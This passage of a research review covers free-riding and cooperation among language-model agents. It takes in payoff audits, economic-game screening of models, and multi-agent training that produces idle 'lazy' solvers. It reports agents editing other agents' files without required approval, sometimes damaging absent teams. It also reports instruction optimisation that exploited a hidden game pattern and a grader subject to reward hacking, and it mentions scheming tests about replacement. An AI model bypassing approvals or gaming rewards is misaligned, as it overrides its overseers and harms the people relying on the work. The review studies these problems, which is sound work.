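The boundary is a share of 0.45 at the basic query cost of 0.10, and 0.55 at a query cost of 0.20. An equal split gives each agent 0.50, which is enough at the lower cost but too little at the higher one.

| Choices in the work stage | Agent's payoff, cost 0.10 | Team's total, cost 0.10 | Agent's payoff, cost 0.20 | Team's total, cost 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
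| Both pay | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Only the teammate pays | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Only the agent pays | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Neither pays | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

If the teammate pays, the agent gains 0.05 by paying too when the cost is 0.10, but loses 0.05 when the cost is 0.20. The team gains either way, by 0.70 at the lower cost and 0.60 at the higher. Malenfant checked the arithmetic with two simple scripts. The script that maximised its own payoff paid at 0.10 but not at 0.20, while the one that maximised the total payoff still paid at 0.20 but not at 0.35.

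An equal split works at 0.10, even though Holmström showed that splits generally fail, because success here is all or nothing. Neither agent can cut its effort slightly and reduce the team's expected reward only a little.

The calculation also assumes that the teammate always pays. If the teammate pays only some of the time, the required share is 0.35 plus the query cost, divided by the probability that the teammate pays. Under an equal split at a cost of 0.10, an agent should pay only if it is at least 90% sure that its teammate will. In a team of ten, where one missing warning ruins the result, each of the other nine would have to pay about 99% of the time. It is always an equilibrium for neither agent to pay, because a lone warning earns the team nothing. An agent that holds back at a cost of 0.10 may therefore be doing so because it doubts its teammate.

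### The private-share test

Malenfant used two designs to test how models respond to these payoffs. In the private-share test, a script that always does its part replaces the teammate, so there is no doubt about what the teammate will do. Each prompt included an instruction to pursue the private payoff and listed what the model would earn from either choice. Five models each made 45 decisions at each of 67 combinations of query cost and reward share, for a total of 3,015 decisions per model. Each model also answered 1,005 questions to check whether it could tell which choice had the higher payoff. Four models answered all of them correctly, and Nemotron-3 Ultra, NVIDIA's large open-weight model, answered 99.7% correctly.

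The table shows how often each model paid. "Just below" and "just above" mean a reward share 0.05 under or over the boundary.

| Model | All shares below the boundary | Just below | At the boundary | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% |
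| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Three models followed the predicted boundary closely. At each of nine query costs, Malenfant estimated the share at which a model began to pay more than half the time. These estimates differed from the predictions by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. Muse and Fable paid more than half the time at every combination of cost and share, so they have no such threshold.

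The close fit for Opus is somewhat misleading because it describes only behaviour near the boundary, where Opus mostly took the extra 0.05 for itself. Across all the combinations where helping lowered its own payoff, Opus helped almost half the time, so it was more willing to help when it had more to lose. Malenfant attributes this to a safety concern that overrides the payoff more often when the conflict is larger. An auditor who tested Opus only near the boundary would have greatly overestimated its free-riding further away.

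The models also had to give a one-line reason for each choice. Just below the boundary, GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron typically compared 0.50 with 0.45 and took the larger amount. Fable typically made the same comparison but turned down the larger amount, in one case writing "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Some of Muse's reasons followed the payoff, and others cited a duty to protect the teammate. These reasons may not describe what caused the choices, but they do show that Fable and Muse had not misread the numbers.

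### The query-cost sweeps

In the sweeps, the same model plays both agents through all four stages. Nothing guarantees that a teammate will pay, post a correct warning or use a warning it receives. The split stays equal while the query cost rises from 0 to 0.40 across nine values, with 45 episodes at each. The next table gives the share of agents that paid at six of these costs.

| Model | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
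|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 77.8% | 70.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 53.3% | 45.6% | 13.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.7% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 53.3% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 48.9% | 38.9% | 35.6% | 31.1% | 20.0% | 24.4% |
| Fable 5 | 55.6% | 26.7% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0% |

All five models paid less often as the cost rose, but only GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus switched cleanly from paying to earning the local reward. Many of Nemotron's replies, like Muse's, were not valid commands, so its figures mix unwillingness to pay with failure to follow the format. These two problems need separate tests. Malenfant's sweeps over team size belong with those tests and raise the same difficulty.

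With an equal split and a query cost of 0.20, GPT-5.6 Sol never paid in the private-share test but paid 77.8% of the time in the sweep. This may be because the sweep pairs a model with a copy of itself. If the two copies are likely to choose alike, the relevant comparison is between both paying and neither paying, and paying is then better up to a cost of 0.30. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of paying fell below half only above that cost, at 0.35.

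A further sweep that varied the team's reward is consistent with this explanation. When each agent's part of the team reward was 0.40 and the query cost was 0.10, an agent with a dependable teammate would have gained 0.05 by holding back. GPT-5.6 Sol still paid the query cost 90.0% of the time, and Opus 88.9%. The prompts may also explain part of the difference, since only the private-share test is known to have shown the model the two payoffs and told it to pursue its own.

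Fable's behaviour changed in the opposite direction. When the teammate was a script, it almost always helped, even though helping reduced its own reward. In the full game, where helping could increase its own reward, it helped only 26.7% of the time at a query cost of 0.10. Bad formatting doesn't explain this, because Fable answered its local question correctly 71.1% of the time. Perhaps it helped more in the private-share test because holding back there was certain to lead to a failure, whereas in the full game a failure was only likely. Malenfant did not test this explanation, and one design is not enough evidence to label Fable either a cooperator or a free-rider.

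### Whether the results apply without a stated payoff

When a prompt states a payoff and tells the model to pursue it, a model that obeys will free-ride whenever doing so gives it a higher payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron did so in every losing case in the private-share test. This is better evidence of obedience than of selfishness, because the prompt told them to pursue their own payoff. A model that follows instructions more reliably can therefore be a worse teammate when the rewards are badly designed.

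Fable, Muse and Opus show that some models will refuse a gain that harms a teammate. The setting probably encouraged this, because the prompts were about hidden dangers and unsafe choices, which developers train models to take seriously. A model that gives up a gain to prevent an unsafe choice might still skip dull work such as checking a teammate's citations, and the game includes no such work.

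Most deployed agents have no payoff in their prompts, so the boundary can't predict what the model itself will do. Malenfant limits the conclusions to behaviour under explicit rewards. In the public goods game by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, described earlier, models were given no goal and their contributions still differed widely, so habits from training must matter. Rauba and colleagues argue that goals can diverge without anyone writing a payoff, but the evidence they cite comes largely from tests of scheming, such as simulations in which a model learns that it may be replaced. Protecting itself from replacement is quite different behaviour from skipping work to save tokens.

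The calculation is still useful in two situations where the prompt contains nothing about rewards. If a developer trains agents on a reward formula, training pushes them towards whatever the formula favours. If an outside company runs an agent, the calculation applies to the company's costs and income.

### A short audit of the rewards

The audit should examine each contribution separately, because the same agent may have good reason to write code but none to review it. The auditor first establishes whether the payoff at stake is the agent's own, as defined by a prompt or training formula, or that of the company operating it. The auditor can then take four steps.

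1. *List the costs.* Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar distinguish explicit costs, such as computing, from implicit ones. The main implicit cost is the income or reward that the agent could have earned by doing something else. In Malenfant's game this forgone reward was three and a half times the basic query cost, so an audit that counted only tokens would have missed most of the cost.
2. *Find the reward share.* This is the part of any extra team reward that reaches the agent or its operator. An operator that receives a flat fee whatever the result has a share of zero.
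3. *Establish what others can observe.* If teammates or customers would notice a missing contribution and respond, multiply the chance of that by what the agent would lose. Visibility without a response doesn't count. When Malenfant had thirteen open-weight models play with signed and unsigned warnings, signing made no reliable difference to how often they paid or succeeded. Signing could hardly have mattered much in that experiment, because with two players an agent already knows who sent a warning about its case.
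4. *Compute the boundary.* Estimate how much the contribution adds to the team's reward on average, allowing for the chance that teammates fail to do their part. Then

boundary share = (direct cost + forgone reward − expected penalty for holding back) ÷ added team reward.

If the agent's share is below the boundary, the rewards favour holding back. If the boundary is above 1 before subtracting any penalty, the agent gives up more by contributing than the team gains, so skipping the contribution is not free-riding.

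Suppose agents from three companies write reports together for a customer who pays $40 for each one it accepts, and the companies split the money equally. One agent could check every source, which would raise the chance of acceptance from 70% to 90% and add $8 to the team's average income per report. The check uses $2 of computing and takes up capacity that could earn the agent's company $3 elsewhere. The company would gain from the check only if its share of the payment were above the boundary of 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%, but its share is 33.3%. It would give up $5 to receive about $2.67, so it does better by skipping the check, which leaves the three companies together $3 worse off per report on average.

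If the company has spare capacity, it no longer forgoes $3 by checking, so the boundary drops to 25% and checking pays. The boundary also drops to 25% if the partners inspect one report in ten and the company would lose $30 of future work if they found a skipped check.

The added reward is usually the hardest figure to estimate, and the answer can depend on it, so the calculation is worth repeating with the lowest and highest plausible values. For example, if the check raises the chance of acceptance by only 10 percentage points, it adds $4 and the boundary with spare capacity is 50%, which again favours skipping the check.

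## Testing models for free-riding before they join a team

Models that face the same payoffs can behave very differently, so a developer who has audited the rewards still needs to know how a particular model responds to them. Economic games are a good first test because they take only minutes and their rules fix which choice is selfish and which is best for the group. How well the results predict behaviour on real tasks is much less certain.

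### What each game measures

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens ran six games on 41 open-weight models. In the standard setup, ten players form two groups of five.

| Game | Each player's choice | Selfish choice | Best for everyone | Can one player gain by abandoning the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
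| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 10, where the lowest effort of all ten players sets the reward | 0 | 10 | No |
| Common pool | How many of 100 shared tokens to take, up to 10; the rest triple and all ten share them | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, but players can then pay to fine members of their own group | 10 | 0 | Yes, unless fined |
| Collective risk | How much to give each round towards a target of 100, with a 50% chance that everyone loses their savings if they miss it | 0 | About 1 | No |
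| O-Ring | How much effort to buy from a shared pool, where one idle worker reduces the team's output to zero | 0 | 6 | No |
| Public goods | How to divide 10 tokens between itself, its group and all ten players | Keep all | Give all to its group | Yes |

The last column, which follows from the payoffs, matters most when screening for free-riders. In the weakest-link game, a player earns twice the lowest effort minus its own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10, and a player that drops to 9 earns only 9. A model that chooses high effort in this game is relying on its teammates to do the same, but it isn't turning down a private gain. In the common-pool game, a player that takes one token gains 1 and loses 0.3 in benefit, while the ten players together lose 3. Only the common-pool and public goods games test whether a model will turn down a private gain that harms the group.

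To compare models across games, the researchers scored each one by its distance from the best outcome, on a scale where 0 is the best choice and 1 the selfish one:

distance = |model's choice − best choice| ÷ |selfish choice − best choice|.

A model that takes 4 tokens from the common pool scores 0.4, and one that gives its group 7 of its 10 tokens in the public goods game scores 0.3. The distance alone can mislead because it ignores the direction of the error. In the O-Ring game, efforts of 2 and 10 both score 0.67, although the first model is shirking and the second is wasting a shared resource.

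### A public goods game with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used only the fifteen-round public goods game described earlier. In each round, the seven agents received 20 tokens each, joined a group with or without sanctions, and chose how much to give to their group's project. The project multiplied the total by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members. In the sanctioning group, each agent could spend up to 20 further tokens on the other members, and each token either added 1 to a member's payoff or removed 3. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone gave everything, and 40 if nobody gave anything. The agents saw anonymous records of recent rounds but could not talk to each other.

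| Model | Pattern over the rounds | Average given, out of 20 | Free-riding choices | Joined the sanctioning group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Increasingly cooperative | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Increasingly cooperative | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Increasingly cooperative | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | Increasingly cooperative | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | Unstable | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
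| o3-mini, medium reasoning | No change | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | No change | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | Unstable | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | Increasingly defecting | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each gave less than every ordinary model, and the researchers suggest that better reasoning may impair cooperation.

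The association in the table is weak evidence that reasoning itself was the cause, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the ordinary models in other ways too. The cleanest comparison is between the three settings of o3-mini, where average giving rose with the amount of reasoning. That result is uncertain because the high setting had only one run. o1-preview also had only one, while the others had five.

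o1-mini also did not behave as if it were carefully calculating its own payoff. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which reduces what a player loses by giving, its average gift fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. This result, too, comes from a single run.

### Forty-one models in six games

Kumar and colleagues ran each game 50 times per model and counted play as near-optimal if it came within 20% of the best outcome. In the weakest-link game, 64% of play was near-optimal, compared with only 2.4% in the public goods game and 0.5% in the common-pool game. In the last two games, a player gains by abandoning the best outcome.

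Not every model was thoroughly selfish. In the common-pool game, small models such as Qwen3-4B took 9.5 to 10 tokens, while larger ones such as Llama-3.3-70B and OLMo 3.1 32B took between 4.1 and 5.3. The larger models' choices were about halfway between the selfish choice and the best one. Across all the games, a tenfold increase in size brought a model about 0.06 closer to the optimum.

Some small models gave too much instead. In the collective-risk game, they gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round, although about 1 from each player would have reached the target. They chose extreme values in most of the games, which suggests they hadn't understood how the games differed.

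Reasoning variants were not clearly less cooperative on average. They scored 0.021 further from the optimum, but the 95% interval runs from 0.067 closer to 0.110 further. Several of these variants had the same weights as a version with reasoning switched off, so this comparison tests the effect of reasoning better than one between unrelated models.

### Whether game scores predict the quality of work

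The same 41 models then worked in teams on scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on data preparation, modelling, evaluation and writing, and all shared one budget of $0.50 to $10. The datasets were synthetic, so the researchers knew the correct findings. A separate model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the reports for accuracy, quality (sound methods and specific results) and completeness (whether all seven sections had real content).

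The next table shows how each game behaviour related to the reports' grades after the researchers controlled for model size, reasoning, scores on three standard benchmarks and the working conditions. Each figure is the change in grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model one standard deviation higher on that behaviour.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
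| More effort in weakest link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More taken in common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | No clear link |
| More taken in common pool with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More given in collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| More bought in O-Ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More given to the group in public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

A model's cooperative profile does predict the quality of its work, as the researchers conclude, but often not in the direction a developer would hope. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, so a developer who chose models by their generosity in that game would have done worse on two of the three measures.

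Only the O-Ring game gave results in the same direction on all three. The researchers interpret buying more from its shared pool as withdrawing from the team's work, but under the game's rules those purchases count as effort. Overspending is a better explanation, since models that bought more than they needed in the game may also have used up the shared budget at work, leaving their teams without the money to finish their reports.

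The large, opposite figures for the two common-pool games deserve little trust. The games are almost identical, so a model that takes a lot in one probably takes a lot in the other, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. When the researchers estimated the game scores separately from the report grades, the two figures for quality shrank to +0.418 and −0.261. The published margins of error are also probably too narrow. The regression uses 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but game scores vary only between models, so there are only 41 independent cases.

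Another result suggests caution about using prompts to raise scores. Asking agents to think about what the other players believed and intended brought their play 0.035 closer to the optimum. The same kind of prompt made the reports slightly more complete but did not improve their accuracy or quality.

### Whether models punish free-riders

In experiments on people, letting participants fine one another usually makes groups more cooperative. Kumar and colleagues cite reductions of 30% to 60% in what people take from a common pool. But in their own experiment on language models, adding sanctions left the models about 0.05 further from the optimum. Players could fine members of their own group but had no way to restrain the other five players.

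Models that can choose between rewards and punishments mostly choose rewards. In the human experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game, people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. The models' ratios of punishments to rewards ranged from 0 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini on its high setting. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote rules for their own group in 30 runs and never proposed that members pay to punish one another. When they proposed penalties, it was always for the software or an overseer to administer them.

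*Outraged AI* (2025), by contrast, found that four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, punished unfair splits of money more often than people did and were less deterred by the cost. Even a split of 16 to 14 sharply increased punishment. Models are evidently willing to punish in some settings, perhaps when they are asked directly whether to do so and the unfairness is obvious. A developer who is counting on teammates to discipline a free-rider should test whether they do so in the team's own setting.

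### Why the two studies disagree about reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, mostly OpenAI's, whereas Kumar and colleagues tested open-weight models from twelve families, some released in 2026. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models and found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

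Cooperation also moved in opposite directions at different companies. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and much of the drop came by GPT-4.1 Nano, which is not a reasoning model. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. A researcher who studied only one company's models over a short period could easily mistake such changes for an effect of reasoning.

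The measured effect of reasoning also depends on which games are used. Kumar and colleagues averaged it over six games, and in three of them a player gains nothing by abandoning the best outcome. If reasoning makes models more selfish only when selfishness benefits them, the average would understate the effect in the other three.

The prompts also differed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told agents to reason deeply about the best strategy when choosing a group, and asked them to justify each choice. Kumar and colleagues asked for numbers only. When Kumar and colleagues tested an alternative wording, the average score changed by just 0.007, but an average over many models can hide a large change in one of them. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project in which members make investments, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7% in a single run,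 while Llama-3.3-70B's contributions barely changed.

### Recognising a textbook game

Both studies used the words "public goods game" in their standard prompts, and textbooks give a standard selfish answer to that game. A model may recognize the game even if the prompt leaves out the name. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model identified an unnamed two-player game as a "Public Goods Game" and explained that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing.

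In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found signs that models respond more to the type of game than to its details. Qwen 2.5 models gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, as theory predicts. But they did not give less when told it was the last round, which is when free-riding is safest.

Some newer models change their behavior in the last round of a repeated game. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of cases in the last round. Newer models can also identify when cooperating is the selfish choice. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated every time in such a game.

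None of these experiments gave a model the same payoffs first as a game and then as ordinary work. A model might give the textbook answer in a game but still check a teammate's code, or it might have learned to be generous in well-known games but skip the check. The scientific reports come closest to testing this, and there the link between behavior in games and behavior at work was weak and often reversed.

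### Teams that help too much

A model that never free-rides can still be a bad teammate. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate tasks in a shared workspace, with no common reward. Each agent could change only its own files, and a reviewer had to approve any change it needed in another agent's files. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often made the changes for each other without approval. This happened in 58.8% of runs across four models on the researchers' own benchmark, and in 95% of runs on a second, more realistic one.

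On tasks with a hidden trap, 43.7% of completed favours damaged the work of a team that was absent and had no say, even though a safe way to help was always available. The helpers earned nothing from the favours, so an auditor checking only for selfishness would have found no fault with them.

This doesn't show that the same agents would take on long or tedious work for a teammate. But it does mean a screening test shouldn't simply reward the most generous model. The test should include at least one case where the right response is to refuse or wait for approval.

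### A screening procedure

A reasonable set of games for a new model is:

- a public goods game, which tests whether it gives when keeping pays more
- a common-pool game, which tests whether it takes too much from a shared budget
- an O-Ring game, which shows whether it wastes shared resources by doing more than the team needs
- a second public goods game in which giving pays for itself, as a check that the model understands the rules.

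For the last of these, the multiplier must be larger than the number of players who share the pool, for example, 6 for five players. A model that still keeps its tokens has probably misread the game.

Kumar and colleagues found that about twenty runs per game give a reliable estimate. Precision depends on the number of runs rather than the number of choices, because choices within a run influence one another. If a model's average gift varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 tokens, five runs leave the average uncertain by about 2.5 tokens either way, and twenty runs by about 0.9. One pass through all six of their games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single scientific report. Twenty passes would therefore take about half an hour.

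The model should play with copies of itself and with the models it will work with. As *CoopEval* (2026) points out, an agent's performance in games like these can be measured only relative to a population of other agents.

The basic prompt should resemble the one the agent will have at work, including any instruction about goals. The auditor can then change one feature at a time:

- *The description.* One version names the game, and another presents the same payoffs as a work task, such as spending part of a token allowance on checking a teammate's sources.
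- *The ending.* One version announces the last round, and another leaves the length open.
- *The partner.* In experiments by Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, telling models that they were playing against themselves changed their average gifts by up to 4.2 points out of 10. With reworded prompts that no longer repeated the rules or asked for reasons, the largest change was 1.3.
- *The language*, if the team will work in more than one. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation often collapsed faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than when they were in English.

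Twenty passes with each of five prompts, the basic one and four variations, would take about two and a half hours at the speed Kumar and colleagues report. The numbers in the prompts also need checking, since the public goods prompt printed in their paper gives the group size as eight when it is five.

If a model gives little under every wording but gives freely when it gets back at least as much as it gives, it is probably trying to maximize its own payoff. It may still work well in a team whose rewards make contributing worthwhile. If its score changes greatly with the wording, the games are a poor guide to how it will behave at work, and the auditor should rely on trials of the real task.

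A poor score is a good reason to run such trials before giving the model a job that takes a lot of effort and is hard for others to check, like reviewing code. A poor score alone doesn't justify rejecting a model that does well in the trials, and it is no evidence that an agent already at work has been free-riding. A model with a good score still needs monitoring, and the score no longer applies once the provider updates the model. By Affonso's figures, a developer who relied on an old test when moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would have seen cooperation fall from 50.3% to 6.3%.

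## Training a team without making one agent idle

Testing helps a developer choose among finished models, and training a team also lets them shape how its agents behave. But training sometimes produces an agent that does almost nothing, even when every agent gets full credit for the team's success.

### One reward for two agents

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of agents to solve mathematics problems. In each pair, a planner decides what to do next and a solver carries it out. In the version with repeated exchanges, each turn consists of a planner's message and the solver's reply, and both agents use the same model weights with different prompts.

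The training method is reinforcement learning. The team attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the text of better attempts more likely and that of worse attempts less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of four attempts are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Every turn of a correct attempt gets the same +1, so if the planner solved the problem and the solver replied with a blank, training makes the blank more likely too.

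Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions deserve the reward. It is hard enough with one agent, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, found only four core methods designed for several agents, against 52 for one agent's reasoning or tool use. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues had already described a "lazy agent" in teams trained on one joint reward in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a lazy agent can arise when one agent learns something useful before its teammate does. The second agent's experiments then mostly disrupt the first, so the second learns to stay inactive.

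### A solver that returned blanks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the same problem in teams trained with ReMA. (This is a different group from the one that ran the model substitution experiment.) In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The solver returned a blank, the planner declared the discussion finished, and the solver submitted 2,520. In other cases the solver just copied or summarised the planner's message.

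The researchers measured a message's influence by blocking the model's attention to its words and comparing the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions barely changed, the message had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence in untrained teams, but the solver's influence fell almost to zero as ReMA training went on.

This measures change rather than help. A misleading message can have a large influence, and a solver that carefully checks a correct plan and agrees with it may have very little.

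The researchers also compared scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Team | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% | 375 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% | 372 |
| Trained with ReMA, then prompted to avoid trivial replies | 75.6% | 378 |
| Trained with the researchers' full method | 78.4% | 392 |

The researchers do not say which team scored 78.4%, but it is almost certainly the one trained with their full method, which scores 78.6% in their main results.

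The first three scores differ by only a few problems, so they are poor evidence that laziness lowered accuracy. The first two also match the scores that Wan and colleagues published for a simpler version of ReMA, in which each agent wrote only once. If Zhang and colleagues took the figures from there, the drop was not caused by long exchanges. The third score is also hard to interpret, because the new prompts both forbade blank replies from the solver and told the planner to leave the final calculation to the solver.

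### The effect of dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to one term in ReMA's training formula. The formula averages over turns so that long conversations don't count for more than short ones, which gives each turn of a conversation with *T* turns a weight of 1/*T*.

| Final answer | Each turn of a two-turn solution | Each turn of a six-turn solution |
|---|---|---|
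| Correct (advantage +1) | +1/2 | +1/6 |
| Wrong (advantage −1) | −1/2 | −1/6 |

Suppose the planner has already written a correct solution. The solver can reply with a blank message, which ends the exchange after two turns, or start a check that takes six turns. Both lead to the right answer, but the training reinforces the blank message three times as strongly as the first step of the check.

The researchers' theorem states when this happens. Take a short and a long solution that start from the same point and earn the same reward, and let *Z* be the size of the adjustment to a turn before the division. The turn in the short solution gets the larger adjustment if

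*Z*(long) ÷ *Z*(short) < *T*(long) ÷ *T*(short).

With six turns against two, the short solution wins unless the undivided adjustment for the long one is at least three times as large.

However, the theorem covers only the size of the adjustment. Zhang and colleagues write that when both solutions fail, the shorter one is penalised less, but their formula gives it the larger penalty, as the table's bottom row shows. If blank and real replies each led to the right answer half the time, the rewards and penalties would cancel out for both kinds. The division favours blanks only where both kinds of reply are more likely than average to lead to the right answer, for instance when the planner has already solved the problem.

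The researchers found that conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, which fits their account. But the division can't be the whole cause, because removing it only reduced the laziness. A blank reply in a successful attempt still gets full credit.

### Three remedies and what each added

The full method, which the researchers call Dr. MAMR, makes three changes.

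1. It drops the division by the number of turns.
2. It adds a small reward for influence on the next message. One conversation gives only a noisy estimate, so the method averages over messages that express nearly the same idea in different attempts. The approach borrows from Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among team members.
3. It lets the solver discard its earlier replies and start again, because longer conversations give it more chances to build on its own mistakes. To judge a restart, the method hides the solver's earlier replies and checks whether the final answer becomes more likely. The restart earns a reward if a correct answer becomes more likely or a wrong one less likely, and a penalty in the reverse cases.

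The next table shows the percentage of problems solved on four sets of mathematics problems when the researchers left out one change at a time.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 41.0 |
| All three changes | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Division kept | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
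| No influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 47.2 |

Leaving out the influence reward lowered scores by about 6 points on average, keeping the division lowered them by about 5, and leaving out restarts lowered them by about 3. These losses add up to 14 points, more than the 9 that the full method gained over ReMA, so the changes seem to depend on each other. The first two tests are small, and a gap of 6.7 points on AIME is a difference of two problems.

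Under the full method, the solver's influence rose throughout training, but this is weak evidence of better teamwork because the method rewarded influence directly. The printed formula for the influence reward subtracts the probability with the message from the probability without it, which would reward the least influential messages, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign.

An alternative is to grade every turn separately. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, using a model trained to judge mathematical reasoning as the grader, training collapsed after 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher grades without doing better work. But their formula adds the grade to a ratio that controls the size of each update, rather than to the reward as is normal, and that alone could have caused the collapse.

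Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tested a more direct remedy on teams in which a thinker writes out its reasoning and a solver then answers. They also had the solver answer alone, and credited the thinker only with the difference between the two results. The thinker gets no credit if its message doesn't change the result, and a penalty if it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

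On MATH500, training with separate credit scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than training with a shared reward for each of four models. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the untrained team scored 74.4%, the team trained on a shared reward 75.4%, and the team trained on separate credit 77.6%. The shared reward slightly improved this team, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported a slight decline. On AMC 2023, the same model did worse with separate credit (45.0%) than with a shared reward (57.5%). All these results come from single runs.

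When Li and colleagues removed the thinker after training, the solver alone still scored 76.0%, more than the whole team trained on a shared reward. The solver's score was also 1.6 points higher than the untrained team's, and the thinker added another 1.6 points.

### A shortcut that replaced the costly check

Training can also remove effort that the team will need later. Malenfant showed this in the game where each agent can pay to find out which of its teammate's options is unsafe. He used GEPA, which improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. The model reads records of its own attempts and their scores, then proposes new instructions, and GEPA keeps those that score better.

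With GEPA, Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid for the check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the standard game, the most valuable option is always unsafe. All three sets of instructions that GEPA produced for Muse exploited this hidden pattern with a rule to avoid that option and take the second most valuable one. The rule is also more profitable than checking, since each agent earns 1.00 if both follow it and answer their local questions, compared with 0.55 if both pay for the check.

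Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed the game. When an option's value no longer predicted whether it was unsafe, team success fell to 12.5%. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, success fell to zero, because following the rule now meant avoiding the right choice.

Muse with its original instructions scored 89.1% and 100% in the two changed games, but there are two reasons to treat these scores with caution. In the last game, an agent can succeed without any warning by taking the most valuable option. The original Muse also paid for the check far more often in the changed games, about 86% of the time. Agents choose whether to pay before they learn anything about the danger, so the increase must come from some other difference between the runs. The drop in performance with the optimised instructions is a much more reliable finding, because the rule explains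 it exactly.

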